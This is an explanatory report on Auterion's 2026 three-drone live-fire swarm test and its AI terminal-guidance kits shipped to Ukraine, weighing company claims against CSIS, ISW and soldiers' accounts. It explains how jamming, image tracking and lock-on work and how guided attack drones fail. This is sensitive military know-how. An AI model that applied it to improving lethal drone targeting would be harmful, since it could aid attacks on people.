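# Auterion's January 2026 drone swarm strike test and its AI guidance kits for Ukraine

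## What Auterion announced, and the ideas needed to follow it

Auterion is a US-German drone software company with headquarters in Arlington, Virginia, and a European base in Munich. On January 19, 2026, it announced that in a live-fire test at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida, one operator had commanded three armed drones that struck three separate targets at the same time. Auterion (2026) called this a "decisive breakthrough in modern warfare". Its founder and chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said the aim was "collapsing the kill chain", by which he meant getting from decision to impact faster than an enemy can react. The company also said it had shipped more than 30,000 of its guidance kits to Ukraine. Outsiders can test Auterion's claims that the Florida strike was a breakthrough and that this way of attacking shortens the kill chain. Both claims compare the new software with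 the ordinary way of flying a small attack drone.

### One pilot, one drone

The ordinary weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone. Its pilot wears goggles that show the picture from a camera on the front of the drone, and flies as if sitting on board. The drone has four propellers and measures roughly 7 to 12 inches a side. Most armed versions fly only once and crash into the target. Jajcay (2025) spent six months as a volunteer on an FPV team in the Donbas and described the work in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*.

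An attack begins with a request from higher command. The crew readies a drone, but about one in four has a fault that keeps it on the ground. The pilot steers the drone by hand all the way to the target, often from as far as 10 kilometres away. The cheap models that Ukrainian forces fly have no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, so pilots rely on their knowledge of the terrain and spoken directions from a navigator, who usually watches the drone's video alongside pictures from reconnaissance aircraft.

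Hobbyists flew these aircraft in races and aerobatic displays before armies took them up, and the design is quick and unstable. The pilot cannot stop to think, because the aircraft cannot really hover, fly slowly or wait above a target. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, so a pilot chasing a fast vehicle is steering at a place the vehicle has already left. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports this lag. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the study in March 2025, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with drone makers.

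All this occupies a trained person from launch to impact, and usually a navigator as well. The standard Ukrainian course lasts about five weeks, but Jajcay thought its graduates still needed a good deal of practice at the front, and a highly proficient pilot takes months to train. Even then, most flights fail. On Jajcay's team, 43 percent of sorties hit the intended target, or 20 to 30 percent counting the requests the team had to turn down. Operators interviewed by CSIS put the success rate at 10 to 15 percent for most missions and 30 to 50 percent for the best pilots. Jajcay's numbers come from one team in one sector with heavy fighting, and the CSIS numbers are people's estimates, so the gap between them is not surprising.

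A force that wants ten such drones in the air at once therefore needs ten pilots. Ukraine has them, but Meier, who sells an alternative, argues that Western buyers do not and will not. "You can't have 10,000 FPV pilots," he told Biggs (2026), in *Auterion conducts live fire swarm drone strike test*, speaking of the United States, Britain and Germany. Radio frequencies are also scarce. Jajcay's team flew on unencrypted analog radio, and in busy parts of the front as many as a dozen teams competed for a handful of frequencies. Teams sometimes waited half an hour for a free one, and training more pilots would have made the wait longer.

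### Jamming, and the last few hundred metres

Jajcay's biggest complaint was the radio link. Jamming means drowning out a radio signal with a stronger one on the same frequencies. It can cut the link between pilot and drone, block satellite navigation, or both. Enemy jamming caused 31 percent of his team's sorties to fail. Another 3 percent or so failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least 3 percent because another drone was using the same channel.

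The link is at its worst near the target, where the pilot needs it most. One reason is that this kind of radio works best with a clear line between the two ends, and as the drone descends towards a target on the ground, hills, trees and buildings come between it and the pilot. Jajcay described a workaround in which the pilot climbs, points the drone at the target, and hopes that momentum carries it there after the video cuts out. This may work against a truck, but it loses much of the precision needed to hit a doorway or a cellar entrance.

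The other reason is that Russian forces put small portable jammers beside whatever they most want to protect, in addition to using some large ones that cover wide areas. According to CSIS, the small jammers have a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. Meier told DroneLife (2024) that jammers sat "on every trench, every tank, every vehicle", so a pilot approaching a tank would lose the video before reaching it.

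A jammer's advantage comes mostly from being close to the drone, because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer is 200 metres from it, both transmitting at the same power, the jammer's signal arrives about 2,500 times stronger. A small battery-powered jammer can therefore overpower a much better transmitter far away. Hambling (2026), in *Pentagon’s Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment*, reported Meier's argument that the same physics favours his product, because drones flying close together are harder to cut off from one another than from a distant operator.

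Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming without AI. Each trails a thin cable back to its pilot, so there is no radio link to jam. According to Jajcay, in June 2025 a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model of similar range. The cable can snag, and the drone cannot easily double back or circle. Each drone also still needs its own pilot, so the cable does not solve the shortage of people.

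### The kill chain

"Kill chain" is military slang for the steps of an attack, from spotting a possible target to checking the attack's effect on it. The usual American version has six steps, which are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It grew out of a remark by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, who predicted in 1996 that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. The last two verbs came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The definitions below follow the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, which is written for large air headquarters, but a company of soldiers in a trench follows the same steps with fewer people.

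Suppose a reconnaissance drone is watching a line of trees, and its camera picks up a dark, square shape that was not there in the morning. This is the *find* step, in which the crew detects a possible target that deserves a closer look. In the *fix* step, they identify the target and locate it precisely enough to attack. Here, they zoom in, compare the shape with earlier pictures and conclude that it is an enemy armoured vehicle and not a tractor, a wreck or a decoy. The vehicle then moves along the trees, and the crew has to keep it in view, which is the *track* step. If they lose it, they must fix it again and may also have to find it again.

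The fourth step is confusingly called *target*, and it requires most of the judgement. Someone decides what the attack should achieve, picks a weapon, and checks the rules of engagement, the law of war, the list of places that nobody may strike and the likely harm to civilians. In the example, an officer asks whether people still live in the farmhouse beside the trees, weighs an FPV drone against a mortar, and approves the drone. In the next step, *engage*, the crew confirms that the vehicle is hostile, and the order goes to the pilot, who flies the drone into the vehicle. To *assess* the result, the reconnaissance crew looks again. The vehicle may be burning, it may have lost a track, or it may be driving away, in which case the officer has to decide whether to send another drone.

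Armed forces have wanted to shorten this sequence for decades. During the 1999 Kosovo war, the US Air Force could sometimes have aircraft near a target 12 minutes after receiving a new reconnaissance picture. General John Jumper wanted "single-digit minutes" between the order to look and the bombs landing. Even in good conditions, Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to strike. He pointed out that a trained mortar crew can land rounds in under five minutes, which is one reason he advised NATO armies to invest in mortars first.

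Auterion's software saves time in what Meier called "decision-to-impact" in the January announcement, a stretch that lies almost wholly inside the engage step. At the pace Jajcay reported, one FPV team attacking three vehicles in turn would need about 45 minutes, while three teams with three free frequencies could do it in 15. A single operator whose drones steer themselves could, if all goes well, match the three teams. Compared with a force that has plenty of pilots, this mainly saves people, but compared with one that has few, it also saves time.

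The rest of the chain is harder to shorten. The Air Force warns that the target step, with its checks and approvals, can be the longest of the six, and an operator with three drones has three targets to check. Some of this work can be done during tracking, and Meier claims that his product does more than speed up flying. He told Hambling that a commander could use Nemyx, Auterion's software for coordinating several drones, to plan a strike and assess the damage afterwards. In an earlier release about a December 2025 test, Auterion quoted him as saying that software should do "the heavy lifting, while humans make the decisions". But the company published no timings for any of the six steps with the January announcement, so it is unclear how much shorter the chain became.

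### Who steers, and who chooses

"Autonomous" is ambiguous in this field because a drone can do one job by itself and depend on a person for the next. CSIS found that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous system" for almost anything without a crew. Auterion's claims are easier to follow if you ask, for any attack, whether a person or software steers the drone and which of them picks the target. These two questions distinguish three degrees of automation.

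With manual control, a person does both, as in the FPV attack above. This was still the norm while the technology behind the test was spreading. Breaking Defense (2025), reporting on the CSIS study, noted that Ukraine had ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, of which only 10,000, or about half of one percent, definitely used AI guidance.

With terminal guidance, a person picks the target and software steers the drone on the final approach. The pilot flies the drone out as usual, finds the vehicle in the camera picture and marks it. In one Ukrainian system that CSIS saw demonstrated, the pilot flips a switch and a red square closes around the target. One program then tracks the vehicle in the image while another flies the drone. The drone no longer needs a signal from the pilot, so if it locks on from outside a 300-metre jamming bubble, it can cross the bubble without a radio link. But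 somebody still has to get the drone to the final approach, and jamming or a hill can end the flight before the pilot has marked anything. The newsletter Trench Art, replying to Jajcay, therefore went a little far in arguing that the spread of this technique had "largely solved" the problem that disillusioned him. The pilot is also busy with one drone until lock-on. For one person to handle three, software must also fly the drones before that moment and keep them out of one another's way.

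The third degree is the autonomous weapon system, which the Pentagon defines as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS saw nothing in Ukraine in early 2025 that fully met this definition. By September 2026, at least a test had come close. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported on a Swedish drone that chose a target and bombed it, using a map that a person had drawn. The boundary between human and machine choice is unclear in such cases, because whoever draws the map makes part of the choice in advance.

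Auterion says the kits it ships to Ukraine provide terminal guidance. The company told Janes, a defence publisher, that the operator designates a target through the drone's camera and the drone then flies itself into it. In Auterion's account of the Florida test, the operator still assigned objectives and authorised the strikes, but software did more of the flying, handling navigation, formation, spacing and the final approach. Hambling wrote that the operator simply clicked on each of the three targets. *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official would not say whether or how the drones had used AI. Katrina Manson watched a later demonstration for Bloomberg, in a feature that InternetUA (2026) carried in Ukrainian. The operator marked five spots on the image of a tank and pressed one button, and five drones flew the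 last 200 metres on their own.

Some descriptions of Nemyx don't make clear who chooses the target. In September 2025, soon after Auterion announced the software, *Auterion Announces New Drone Swarm Strike AI* (McNabb, 2025) described a demonstration video of a swarm "autonomously engaging" tank targets, a phrase that fits either the second degree or the third. Meier was more exact in August 2026, when he told Manson that drones with Auterion's technology had carried out hundreds of strikes in Ukraine in which AI helped to pick out the target, and that a human commander always checked such a target before allowing the attack. He also said the technology could already run the whole process without a human commander. The figure of hundreds is Meier's own, and a representative of Ukraine's armed forces told Manson he could not comment on it.

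## 2017 to 2024: from an open-source autopilot to a guidance computer for attack drones

The software behind those strikes began as a student project. In 2008 Lorenz Meier, a master's student at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, wanted to make a drone fly itself using a camera. Hardly any of the necessary technology existed, so he recruited 14 fellow students to help him build the aircraft, electronics and flight software. According to the history on Auterion's website, the team, which called itself Pixhawk, won the indoor autonomy category of a European competition for miniature aircraft in 2009. The students published their code as open source, so anyone may read, change and build on it.

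### An autopilot that anyone could use

On a small drone, the autopilot is a circuit board and a program that together hold the aircraft steady and carry out orders such as "fly to this point". Pixhawk's early design did not scale, so in 2011 the team threw away three years of work and started again. The new autopilot was PX4, which still underlies Auterion's products. Meier's group also created MAVLink, a shared format for messages between a drone and its ground station, which other autopilot projects soon adopted. Dronecode, a non-profit foundation, has looked after PX4 since 2014 to keep it open to every manufacturer on equal terms. By about 2019, more than 600 people were contributing code.

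Meier and Kevin Sartori founded Auterion in 2017, according to both the company's own history and Dronecode, but accounts differ on where. Greater Zurich Area, an agency that attracts businesses to the region, wrote that they founded it in the United States, whereas Dronecode described it in its early days as a Zurich firm. Auterion did not move its headquarters to Arlington until May 2024, according to its announcement at the time. Reporters have called the company Swiss, US-Swiss and US-German, and each label has some basis.

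PX4 was free, so Auterion sold a tested version with technical support to drone makers who did not want to maintain the code themselves. In May 2020 it added Skynode, a device that combined the autopilot, a second computer for apps, and a mobile data connection. The company's announcements from these years are about mapping, power-line inspection and parcel delivery. An announcement from June 2020 describes a drone that carried COVID-19 samples to a laboratory.

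### From unarmed scouts to weapons

Auterion received military funding early, announcing a $2 million contract in April 2019 with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The Pentagon wanted an alternative to Chinese drones, and open-source software that no single supplier controlled suited it well. In *The DIU standardizes on PX4 and MAVLink for small commercial drones* (2020), Auterion was careful to describe the aircraft as "small unarmed reconnaissance drones". It had reason to be careful, since its code of ethics, as Greater Zurich Area noted at about that time, expressly excluded weaponised technologies and any whose principal purpose was to injure people.

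That rule was already under strain before the company sold any weapon technology. Reconnaissance drones find, fix and track targets in the kill chain, even if another weapon destroys them. In 2020 Auterion's software was running on one such drone, the Vector, made by the German firm Quantum Systems. The Vector was first used in the war in Ukraine in the spring of 2022, according to the German broadcaster DW, and Janes counted 438 orders for Ukraine by the end of May 2023. CSIS describes Vectors there locating targets and passing the coordinates to heavier strike drones. If those Vectors still ran the software that Auterion had advertised in 2020, the company's code was helping to direct attacks while its ethics rule against weapons was still formally in place.

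Auterion could not keep PX4 itself out of weapons either. In spring 2024 the Swiss public broadcaster RTS reported that the Israeli army used PX4 and that the software had been found in Ukrainian drones. Swissinfo's *Swiss-designed software steers kamikaze drones* carried the findings in English, including Auterion's confirmation that it knew its technology was used in conflicts. ETH Zurich called this regrettable but said it had no legal recourse, because anyone may adapt open-source code.

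The developers of ArduPilot, a rival open-source autopilot, took a firmer line. Their code of conduct forbids contributors from intentionally modifying the software to support weapons. The rule doesn't bind other people who download the code, and CSIS found a Ukrainian company, ZIR System, using ArduPilot in guidance kits for strike drones. Auterion could have avoided taking part by staying out of the arms business, but that would not have stopped others from using open-source autopilots in weapons.

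Meier told Breaking Defense, in *Skynode S*, that when he began in 2008 the world was more peaceful and he was interested in disaster recovery and navigation in cities. The world had since become more dangerous, he said, and there was "a moral obligation to not withhold our technology from defense", including for lethal uses. The current version of Auterion's *Code of ethics* reflects this change of mind and no longer bans weapons. In it, the company promises not to withhold technology from democratic institutions, to work only with elected governments in countries with a free press, and to avoid technologies whose purposes violate international law.

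Auterion must have made the change between 2020 and June 2024, when it cited the new commitment in a press release. The technical work seems to have started towards the end of that period. Auterion's *Launching the new Vision Kit S* (November 2023) lists "targeting" last among the possible uses of a new camera kit, after obstacle avoidance, precision landing and reading QR codes. "Targeting" may not have referred to weapons, but in June 2024 Meier spoke of "a very intense six months" of work on the tracking software, which puts its start around the beginning of 2024.

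### What Skynode S adds to a drone

Auterion announced Skynode S on June 27, 2024, as an all-in-one computer for small unmanned systems. A second announcement the next day presented technology "for kinetic military use", meaning use in physical attacks. A few days later Ball (2024), in *Integrated UAS Autopilot & Mission Computer with Onboard Computer Vision*, recommended the same board for commercial work.

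On an ordinary FPV drone, no computer uses the camera picture, and the flight controller only turns the pilot's stick movements into motor speeds. Skynode S puts a flight controller and a second, more powerful computer on one board smaller than a hand. The second computer can analyse the video in flight and pass steering instructions straight to the flight controller. The board has no military function by itself. According to *Auterion’s Skynode S Counters Russian Jamming* (Magill, 2024), military customers also get an app called Track and Intercept, which does the targeting.

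Auterion said Skynode S costs about as much as a smartphone. The Decoder's *Auterion presents autonomous drone chip Skynode S for combat use* gives a mid-three-digit dollar price, with a special rate for Ukraine. This is cheap for a guided weapon but not for an FPV drone. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS that its guidance module cost $50 to $100.

The company had Ukrainian competitors from early on. Drone makers told CSIS that a system called VGI-9 was among the most widely used, and GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports on another from NORDA Dynamics. Breaking Defense judged in June 2024 that the makers of Russia's Lancet attack drone had tried automatic final guidance and apparently failed. By March 2025 the problems seemed to be over, and Russian crews were using the feature in about a third of Lancet attacks.

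### What Auterion said about combat in 2024

Auterion said from the start that Ukrainian customers had already used Skynode S successfully at the front. Its claims about the device's performance are less clear, partly because the June release exists in two wordings. In one, Auterion (2024) promised "immunity to jamming" without qualification and said the technology raised success rates "from 20% to over 90%". In the other, Auterion (2024) limited the immunity to the "terminal approach phase" and gave no success rate. DroneDJ's *The anti-jamming tech helping Ukraine combat drones at the cost of smartphones* (2024) repeated the first wording, including the percentages, on July 8.

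Only the narrower wording fits the technology, since terminal guidance does nothing against jamming until the pilot has marked a target.

According to The Decoder, Meier also gave different numbers, saying that the first deployments had achieved a 100 percent hit rate, compared with 20 to 40 percent for manually flown drones that lose their link. He did not expect the rate to stay that high, which was reasonable because a perfect hit rate usually comes from a small sample. He told Magill that he could not give precise details of how the drones were used in Ukraine, although he called the technology "combat-proven".

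None of these figures came with a number of flights or a definition of an attempt. If 100 drones take off, 50 are lost to faults, hills and jamming before the pilot can mark a target, and 45 of the rest hit, the success rate is 90 percent counted from when the pilot marks the target but 45 percent counted from take-off. Either rate could be reported honestly. Without these details, the 2024 figures show little more than that the device sometimes worked in combat. Fuller field evidence was not available until the large deliveries of 2025.

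### From the pilot's tap to the impact

Once the target is in view, the pilot taps or clicks on it in the video and switches to terminal guidance. Designating the target "is a human decision", Meier told Breaking Defense in the June 2024 interview, "but everything from there is fully automated."

The software then has to follow the marked object through the video. Programs of this kind generally store an image of the object and look for the best match in each new frame. At 30 frames a second, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour moves only about half a metre between frames, so the match should be close to the truck's previous position. However, the truck grows in the picture as the drone approaches, and its outline changes when it turns, so the program has to keep updating the stored image. In The Fourth Law's version, which CSIS saw demonstrated, a separate neural network continually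 redraws the edges of the target for this purpose.

Meanwhile, the autopilot steers. If the truck drifts left in the picture, the drone turns left, and it keeps correcting this way until impact. Because the drone steers by the picture, it does not need a satellite position for itself or the target. The method therefore also works on moving vehicles, whose coordinates would be out of date within seconds.

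If the radio link now fails, the attack continues because the camera, tracking program and autopilot are all on the drone. Some systems give the pilot limited control while the link lasts. With VGI-9, for example, the pilot can nudge the drone towards a weaker part of a tank. Once the link is lost, the pilot can no longer correct the drone or see what it hits.

Meier compared this degree of automation to the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile that soldiers can "fire and forget" after they have specified the target. The comparison holds for the final approach, but the drone pilot picks the target only near the end of the flight, whereas a Javelin crew does so before launch.

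Khomenko (2025), in *Pentagon Supercharges Ukraine’s Drones With 33,000 AI Guidance Systems*, reported that Skynode S lets a drone detect and follow moving targets up to one kilometre away, which would let the pilot hand over control at that distance. In a brochure from the third quarter of 2025, Auterion (2025) advertised attacks on static and moving targets "from over 1000m". Neither described the target, the camera or the weather. The claim is plausible, because CSIS found that the range of Ukrainian target recognition systems had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. Simple geometry shows why the conditions matter. At a distance of one kilometre, a camera with a 90-degree field of view covers a strip two kilometres across. If its picture is 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel spans two metres and a seven-metre tank is only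 three or four pixels long, which leaves little for the drone to follow.

The full kilometre is not necessary for beating the small jammers beside Russian vehicles. A reliable lock from 500 metres would do.

### Following, recognising and navigating

Descriptions of "AI drones" often conflate three abilities that a drone can have separately. Terminal guidance depends on tracking, which means following a particular object that somebody has marked. The software does not have to identify the object, so if the pilot marks a haystack instead of a tank, the drone flies to the haystack.

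Recognition means sorting objects into categories. Developers train the software on large numbers of labelled pictures until it can identify a group of pixels as probably a truck or a howitzer. ZIR System's kit, for instance, distinguishes infantry, artillery, tanks, civilian cars and several other classes. Recognition may help a tired pilot spot a vehicle under trees. A weapon would also need it to choose its own targets, so the difference between tracking and recognition matters. The usual terminology blurs that difference. CSIS, following common practice, counts tracking as the last stage of "automatic target recognition".

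In 2024 Meier said Skynode S's role in targeting was limited to tracking. "We're not picking targets autonomously," he told Breaking Defense, because that would raise "a whole new set of ethical considerations". The Decoder quotes him as having "serious concerns about anything more autonomous".

Some of what the company was developing at the time was hard to reconcile with this. Breaking Defense reported that Auterion was working on an upgrade that would make drones home in on radio and radar signals. According to the article, it should be possible to load such a drone with a library of enemy transmissions and launch it in the general direction of a jammer to find and destroy it. A person would choose the type of target and the area, and software would choose the individual target. Guided missiles have attacked radars this way since the 1980s, but it leaves more of the choice to software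 than when a pilot taps on a tank.

Navigating by camera means finding the drone's own position rather than the target's. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a computer on the drone can compare the ground below with stored satellite maps, or estimate how far the drone has moved from the way the ground shifts in the picture. This helps the drone reach the right area. Skydio, an American drone maker, told CSIS that its camera navigation at first worked only below 30 metres, because from higher up the software could not find enough visual detail, and that engineers later extended it to 300 metres. Breaking Defense describes map-matching as something that users can link to the Skynode S board, alongside jamming-resistant antennas, so a drone with terminal guidance does not necessarily have it. Confusingly, the Ukrainian military calls terminal guidance "last-mile navigation".

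### How terminal guidance fails

Most of the failures occur because the drone steers by a picture. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a digest of David Hambling's article for that magazine, quotes "Michael", who commanded the Ukrainian National Guard's Typhoon drone unit and had tried AI guidance at the front. He called the results "quite inconclusive". The software could lock on, but "the target needed to be highly distinguishable from the background". Summer was especially difficult. Soldiers in woodland were hard to track, and the low-resolution cameras on most FPV drones made tracking harder still. He saw a use for the technology against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads, where targets stand out. The article does not name the system he tried, so his experience is stronger evidence against the technique in general than against Auterion's version.

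Poor light has much the same effect as a poor camera. According to CSIS, night, fog, rain and snow degrade both ordinary and infrared cameras. Auterion's brochure mentions infrared compatibility, which helps in the dark, but thick fog can block infrared too.

Smoke and cover interrupt the tracking. When a tank drives behind a barn, the program has nothing to match and must either wait for the tank to reappear or predict where it will come out. If the tank stops behind the barn, the prediction is wrong. A half-hidden tank can cause a slower failure. As the program refreshes its stored image of the tank, some of the hedge in front gets into the image, and after enough frames the drone may be following the hedge. Smoke from a burning vehicle or a smoke grenade can cause either failure. Meier said that Auterion's tracker could follow a target "even if it moves, if it turns, if anything changes",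 but he gave no figures for how often it did so when the target was out of sight for a few seconds.

Look-alike objects are a problem because the program works by resemblance. When two trucks of the same model pass each other on a road, the best match in the next frame may be the wrong truck. This hardly matters to the attacker if both trucks are in a military convoy, but on a road that civilians also use, the wrong match could be a civilian vehicle.

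Both armies in Ukraine also put out decoys, such as inflatable tanks and dummy guns. Tracking doesn't help against them, because once the pilot has been fooled, the drone follows the decoy. Recognition software might help by warning the pilot, but the CSIS study gives mixed evidence. Its summary says AI counters decoys that deceive the human eye, while a later chapter lists decoys among the most pressing problems for the same software. Probably both are true at different times, because each side changes its decoys and developers then have to retrain their programs with new pictures.

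Even a drone that reaches the right vehicle may do little damage. Small drones carry small charges, so an experienced pilot aims for a weak spot, such as the thin armour at the back of a tank's turret. CSIS found that guidance systems could reliably bring a drone to a tank or a trench but not to a chosen point on it. Operators spoke of a "reasonable impact radius". Some attacks counted as hits will therefore leave a tank damaged but repairable.

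The last kind of failure starts with the pilot's choice of target. A person looking at a small, noisy picture may mistake a tractor for a gun carrier, or an ambulance for an army truck, and tracking software will follow the wrong vehicle as accurately as it would a real target. A correct choice can also become wrong during the flight. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover the advertised kilometre, and in that time a civilian car can pull up beside the target, or soldiers can climb out of it with their hands raised. A pilot with a working video link might notice and steer away. If a jammer has cut the link, which is the situation the product is designed for, nobody can call the drone back, which creates a legal problem as well as a danger to the people in the car.

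## 2025: 33,000 kits for Ukraine, and what is known of their effect

On July 28, 2025, Auterion (2025) announced it would deliver 33,000 strike kits to Ukraine under a $50 million Pentagon contract. Each kit consists of a Skynode computer, a camera and a radio, and gives an ordinary FPV drone terminal guidance. Meier said that Auterion had already shipped thousands of its systems to Ukraine and that the new order would increase its support "more than tenfold". That puts earlier shipments at about 3,000.

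A pilot still picks the target for the converted drones, so they don't meet the Pentagon's definition of "autonomous weapons systems", as the announcement called them. Meier said human operators would keep the final authority over targets, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI drone kits under US defense deal*.

An order of this size should have produced much better evidence than the few percentages Auterion gave in 2024, but little of it has become public.

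### What reached Ukraine

In its announcement, Auterion committed only to starting shipments in 2025. Meier told the Financial Times that the company would finish them by the end of that year, according to Katsimon's (2025) summary for the news site Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones*.

Auterion said that by January 2026 more than 30,000 kits had gone to Ukraine. Meier told Biggs that week, "We've shipped over 30,000 units last year," but didn't specify that all of them went there. In July 2026 a company representative put the total for Ukraine so far at about 40,000 units, according to Breaking Defense's *Auterion, Ukrainian drone-maker Skyfall to supply 50,000 FPVs* (2026). These numbers are consistent with one another. About 3,000 early kits plus 33,000 new ones make 36,000, so if the July figure is right, Auterion had probably completed the contract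 by then and sent a few thousand more. Whether it met the deadline is less clear, since "more than 30,000" could mean 33,000 or a couple of thousand fewer.

All of these counts come from Auterion. Many outlets covered the contract, but the Kyiv Independent and Ukrainska Pravda relied on the Financial Times, which relied on Meier, and others quoted the company's statement. Neither the Pentagon nor Ukraine's Ministry of Defence seems to have said publicly how many kits arrived. Their silence is only weak evidence against the company's counts, because armies at war rarely publish their weapons stocks. A supplier also seems unlikely to invent 30,000 deliveries to a customer as prominent as the Pentagon.

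Still, delivery forecasts warrant some caution. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Kyiv was about to receive tens of thousands of Auterion's miniature computers. The Ukrainian defence site Militarnyi carried the story under the headline *Ukraine orders thousands of Skynode modules for drone machine vision*. A year later, Meier still put past shipments in the thousands. Perhaps the money came late, or the first forecast was too hopeful.

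The kits also have to be installed on drones, which CSIS found can be slow. ZIR System, the Ukrainian maker of a similar kit, has ready-made settings for common quadcopters, but each new type of drone needs manual adjustment, and the whole process takes several weeks to a month. Many cheap drones also need a digital camera in place of their analog one. Neither Auterion nor Ukrainian officials have published a count of installed kits. The 50,000 drones in the July 2026 order avoid the installation delay because they come with the kit already fitted.

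Auterion said in the July 2025 announcement, before the big delivery, that Ukrainian forces had already proved the kit "extensively" at the front. The only public number since then came from Meier, who told Bloomberg in August 2026 that AI had helped to pick out the target in hundreds of strikes. That number can't be used as a count of attacks with the kit, because in the ordinary version the pilot finds the target without such help. The true number of attacks could be in the hundreds or the tens of thousands.

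### A few days' supply of drones

Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Espreso's *Pentagon taps Auterion for massive AI drone boost to Ukraine* (2025), which cites Reuters for the number. The 33,000 kits would equip about 0.7 percent of those drones.

Drone deliveries fell short of the plan. Towards the end of the year, the Defence Ministry expected its forces to have received about 3 million drones, as Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) reported. That raises the kits' share to 1.1 percent of drones delivered, or about four days' supply. In January 2026, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put the country's production capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, so the share will shrink again unless orders for guidance grow as fast as drone production.

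However, the order was more than three times the 10,000 AI-guided drones that CSIS could confirm for Ukraine in 2024. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, cautioned in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) that the true total for 2024 might be much higher. She also estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. On the numbers above, that would have meant well over a million drones, and Auterion's kits would have supplied a small part of them. There is no public count of how close Ukraine came to that share.

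### Hit rates with and without guidance

The most widely quoted evidence that terminal guidance works comes from Bondar's study. She concluded that it raises the success rate of a drone attack from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so crews often need only one or two drones where they used to need eight or nine. CSIS does not describe any measurement behind these figures. Bondar interviewed people in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, and they agreed that the figures were correct.

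The numbers are at least consistent. Using eight or nine drones per target means a hit rate of 11 or 12 percent, and a 75 percent hit rate means using one and a third drones per target on average. But the interviewees' agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because some of them make guidance modules, and soldiers and engineers who talk to each other all the time may have picked up the same estimate.

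Bondar also described strikes as becoming "three to four times more likely to succeed". That matches a rise from 20 percent to 70, but a rise from 10 percent to 80 would be eightfold. A crew that hits 15 times in 100 would hit 45 to 60 times if its success rate tripled or quadrupled, rather than 70 to 80. The difference matters when deciding whether an expensive kit is worth buying.

The two success rates may also start counting at different points in a mission. The rate for manual flying seems to cover whole missions, while the rate for guided drones may cover only those that got close enough to lock on to a target. Jajcay's records from the Donbas suggest how much guidance could help. His team hit the intended target on 43 percent of sorties and lost about 37 percent to enemy jamming, Ukrainian jamming and crowded channels. If guidance had saved all of those lost drones, the team would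 have reached 80 percent, but it would have saved fewer because some must have lost their signal before the pilot had found anything to mark. For a team like his, 70 to 80 percent is therefore close to the most that guidance could achieve. A weaker team has more to gain, since the software also replaces clumsy flying.

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), published by the Institute for the Study of War three months after the CSIS study, was much less favourable. It concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale in early June. The institute, a Washington research group that tracks the war, cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing such drones for almost two years. He called the technology "raw" and said its performance was mediocre on the small drones that crews fly at the front. Guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer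 distances. On quadcopters it had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres, half the distance that Auterion advertises.

He also said that Ukrainian crews struggled even to get these quadcopters within range of a target. The head of another Ukrainian drone company had given a reason in the summer of 2024, saying that the Russians were jamming along the front line instead of close to the target, so crews had difficulty keeping contact from launch onwards. The usual argument for terminal guidance assumes that the pilot has a good signal until the drone enters a small jammed area around a tank, but where the jamming starts at the front line, the drone may never get that far.

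CSIS and the institute examined the same technology only a few months apart, and they probably disagree because its performance varied. CSIS mostly describes products that their makers considered ready, including one that could strike vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, whereas the manufacturer in the institute's account described a frustrating development project. Differences in cameras, targets and seasons, like those the National Guard's Typhoon commander noticed, would widen the gap further. The best modules may well reach 70 percent in good conditions, but that figure is a poor guide to an average crew's results over a year.

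### Newer evidence, and evidence about other products

Measured hit rates from 2026 are hard to find, and the available evidence is mixed and concerns other companies' drones. A source told Janes that most Ukrainian strikes with the Hornet, an American attack drone, had used its AI guidance and targeting. Although this doesn't show how often the strikes hit, it is mildly encouraging, because crews presumably would not keep using a feature that made them miss.

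Soldiers' reports on the HX-2, an AI-equipped attack drone from the German company Helsing, were much worse. DW recounted press reports from early 2026 of technical problems during trial deployments in 2025. The newspaper Die Welt had written that many of the drones were not fit to fly or crashed soon after take-off, and that few hit their targets. A crash at launch is not evidence of how well the drone's software tracks a tank, but an honest hit rate counts it as a failure, and the buyer has still paid for the guidance.

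The manual hit rate also changes over time. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's programme for defence start-ups, told Euromaidan Press that the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. If so, comparing a new guided drone with a manual rate from 2024 understates the benefit of guidance. The guided rate may be falling too, as the Russians adapt to guided drones.

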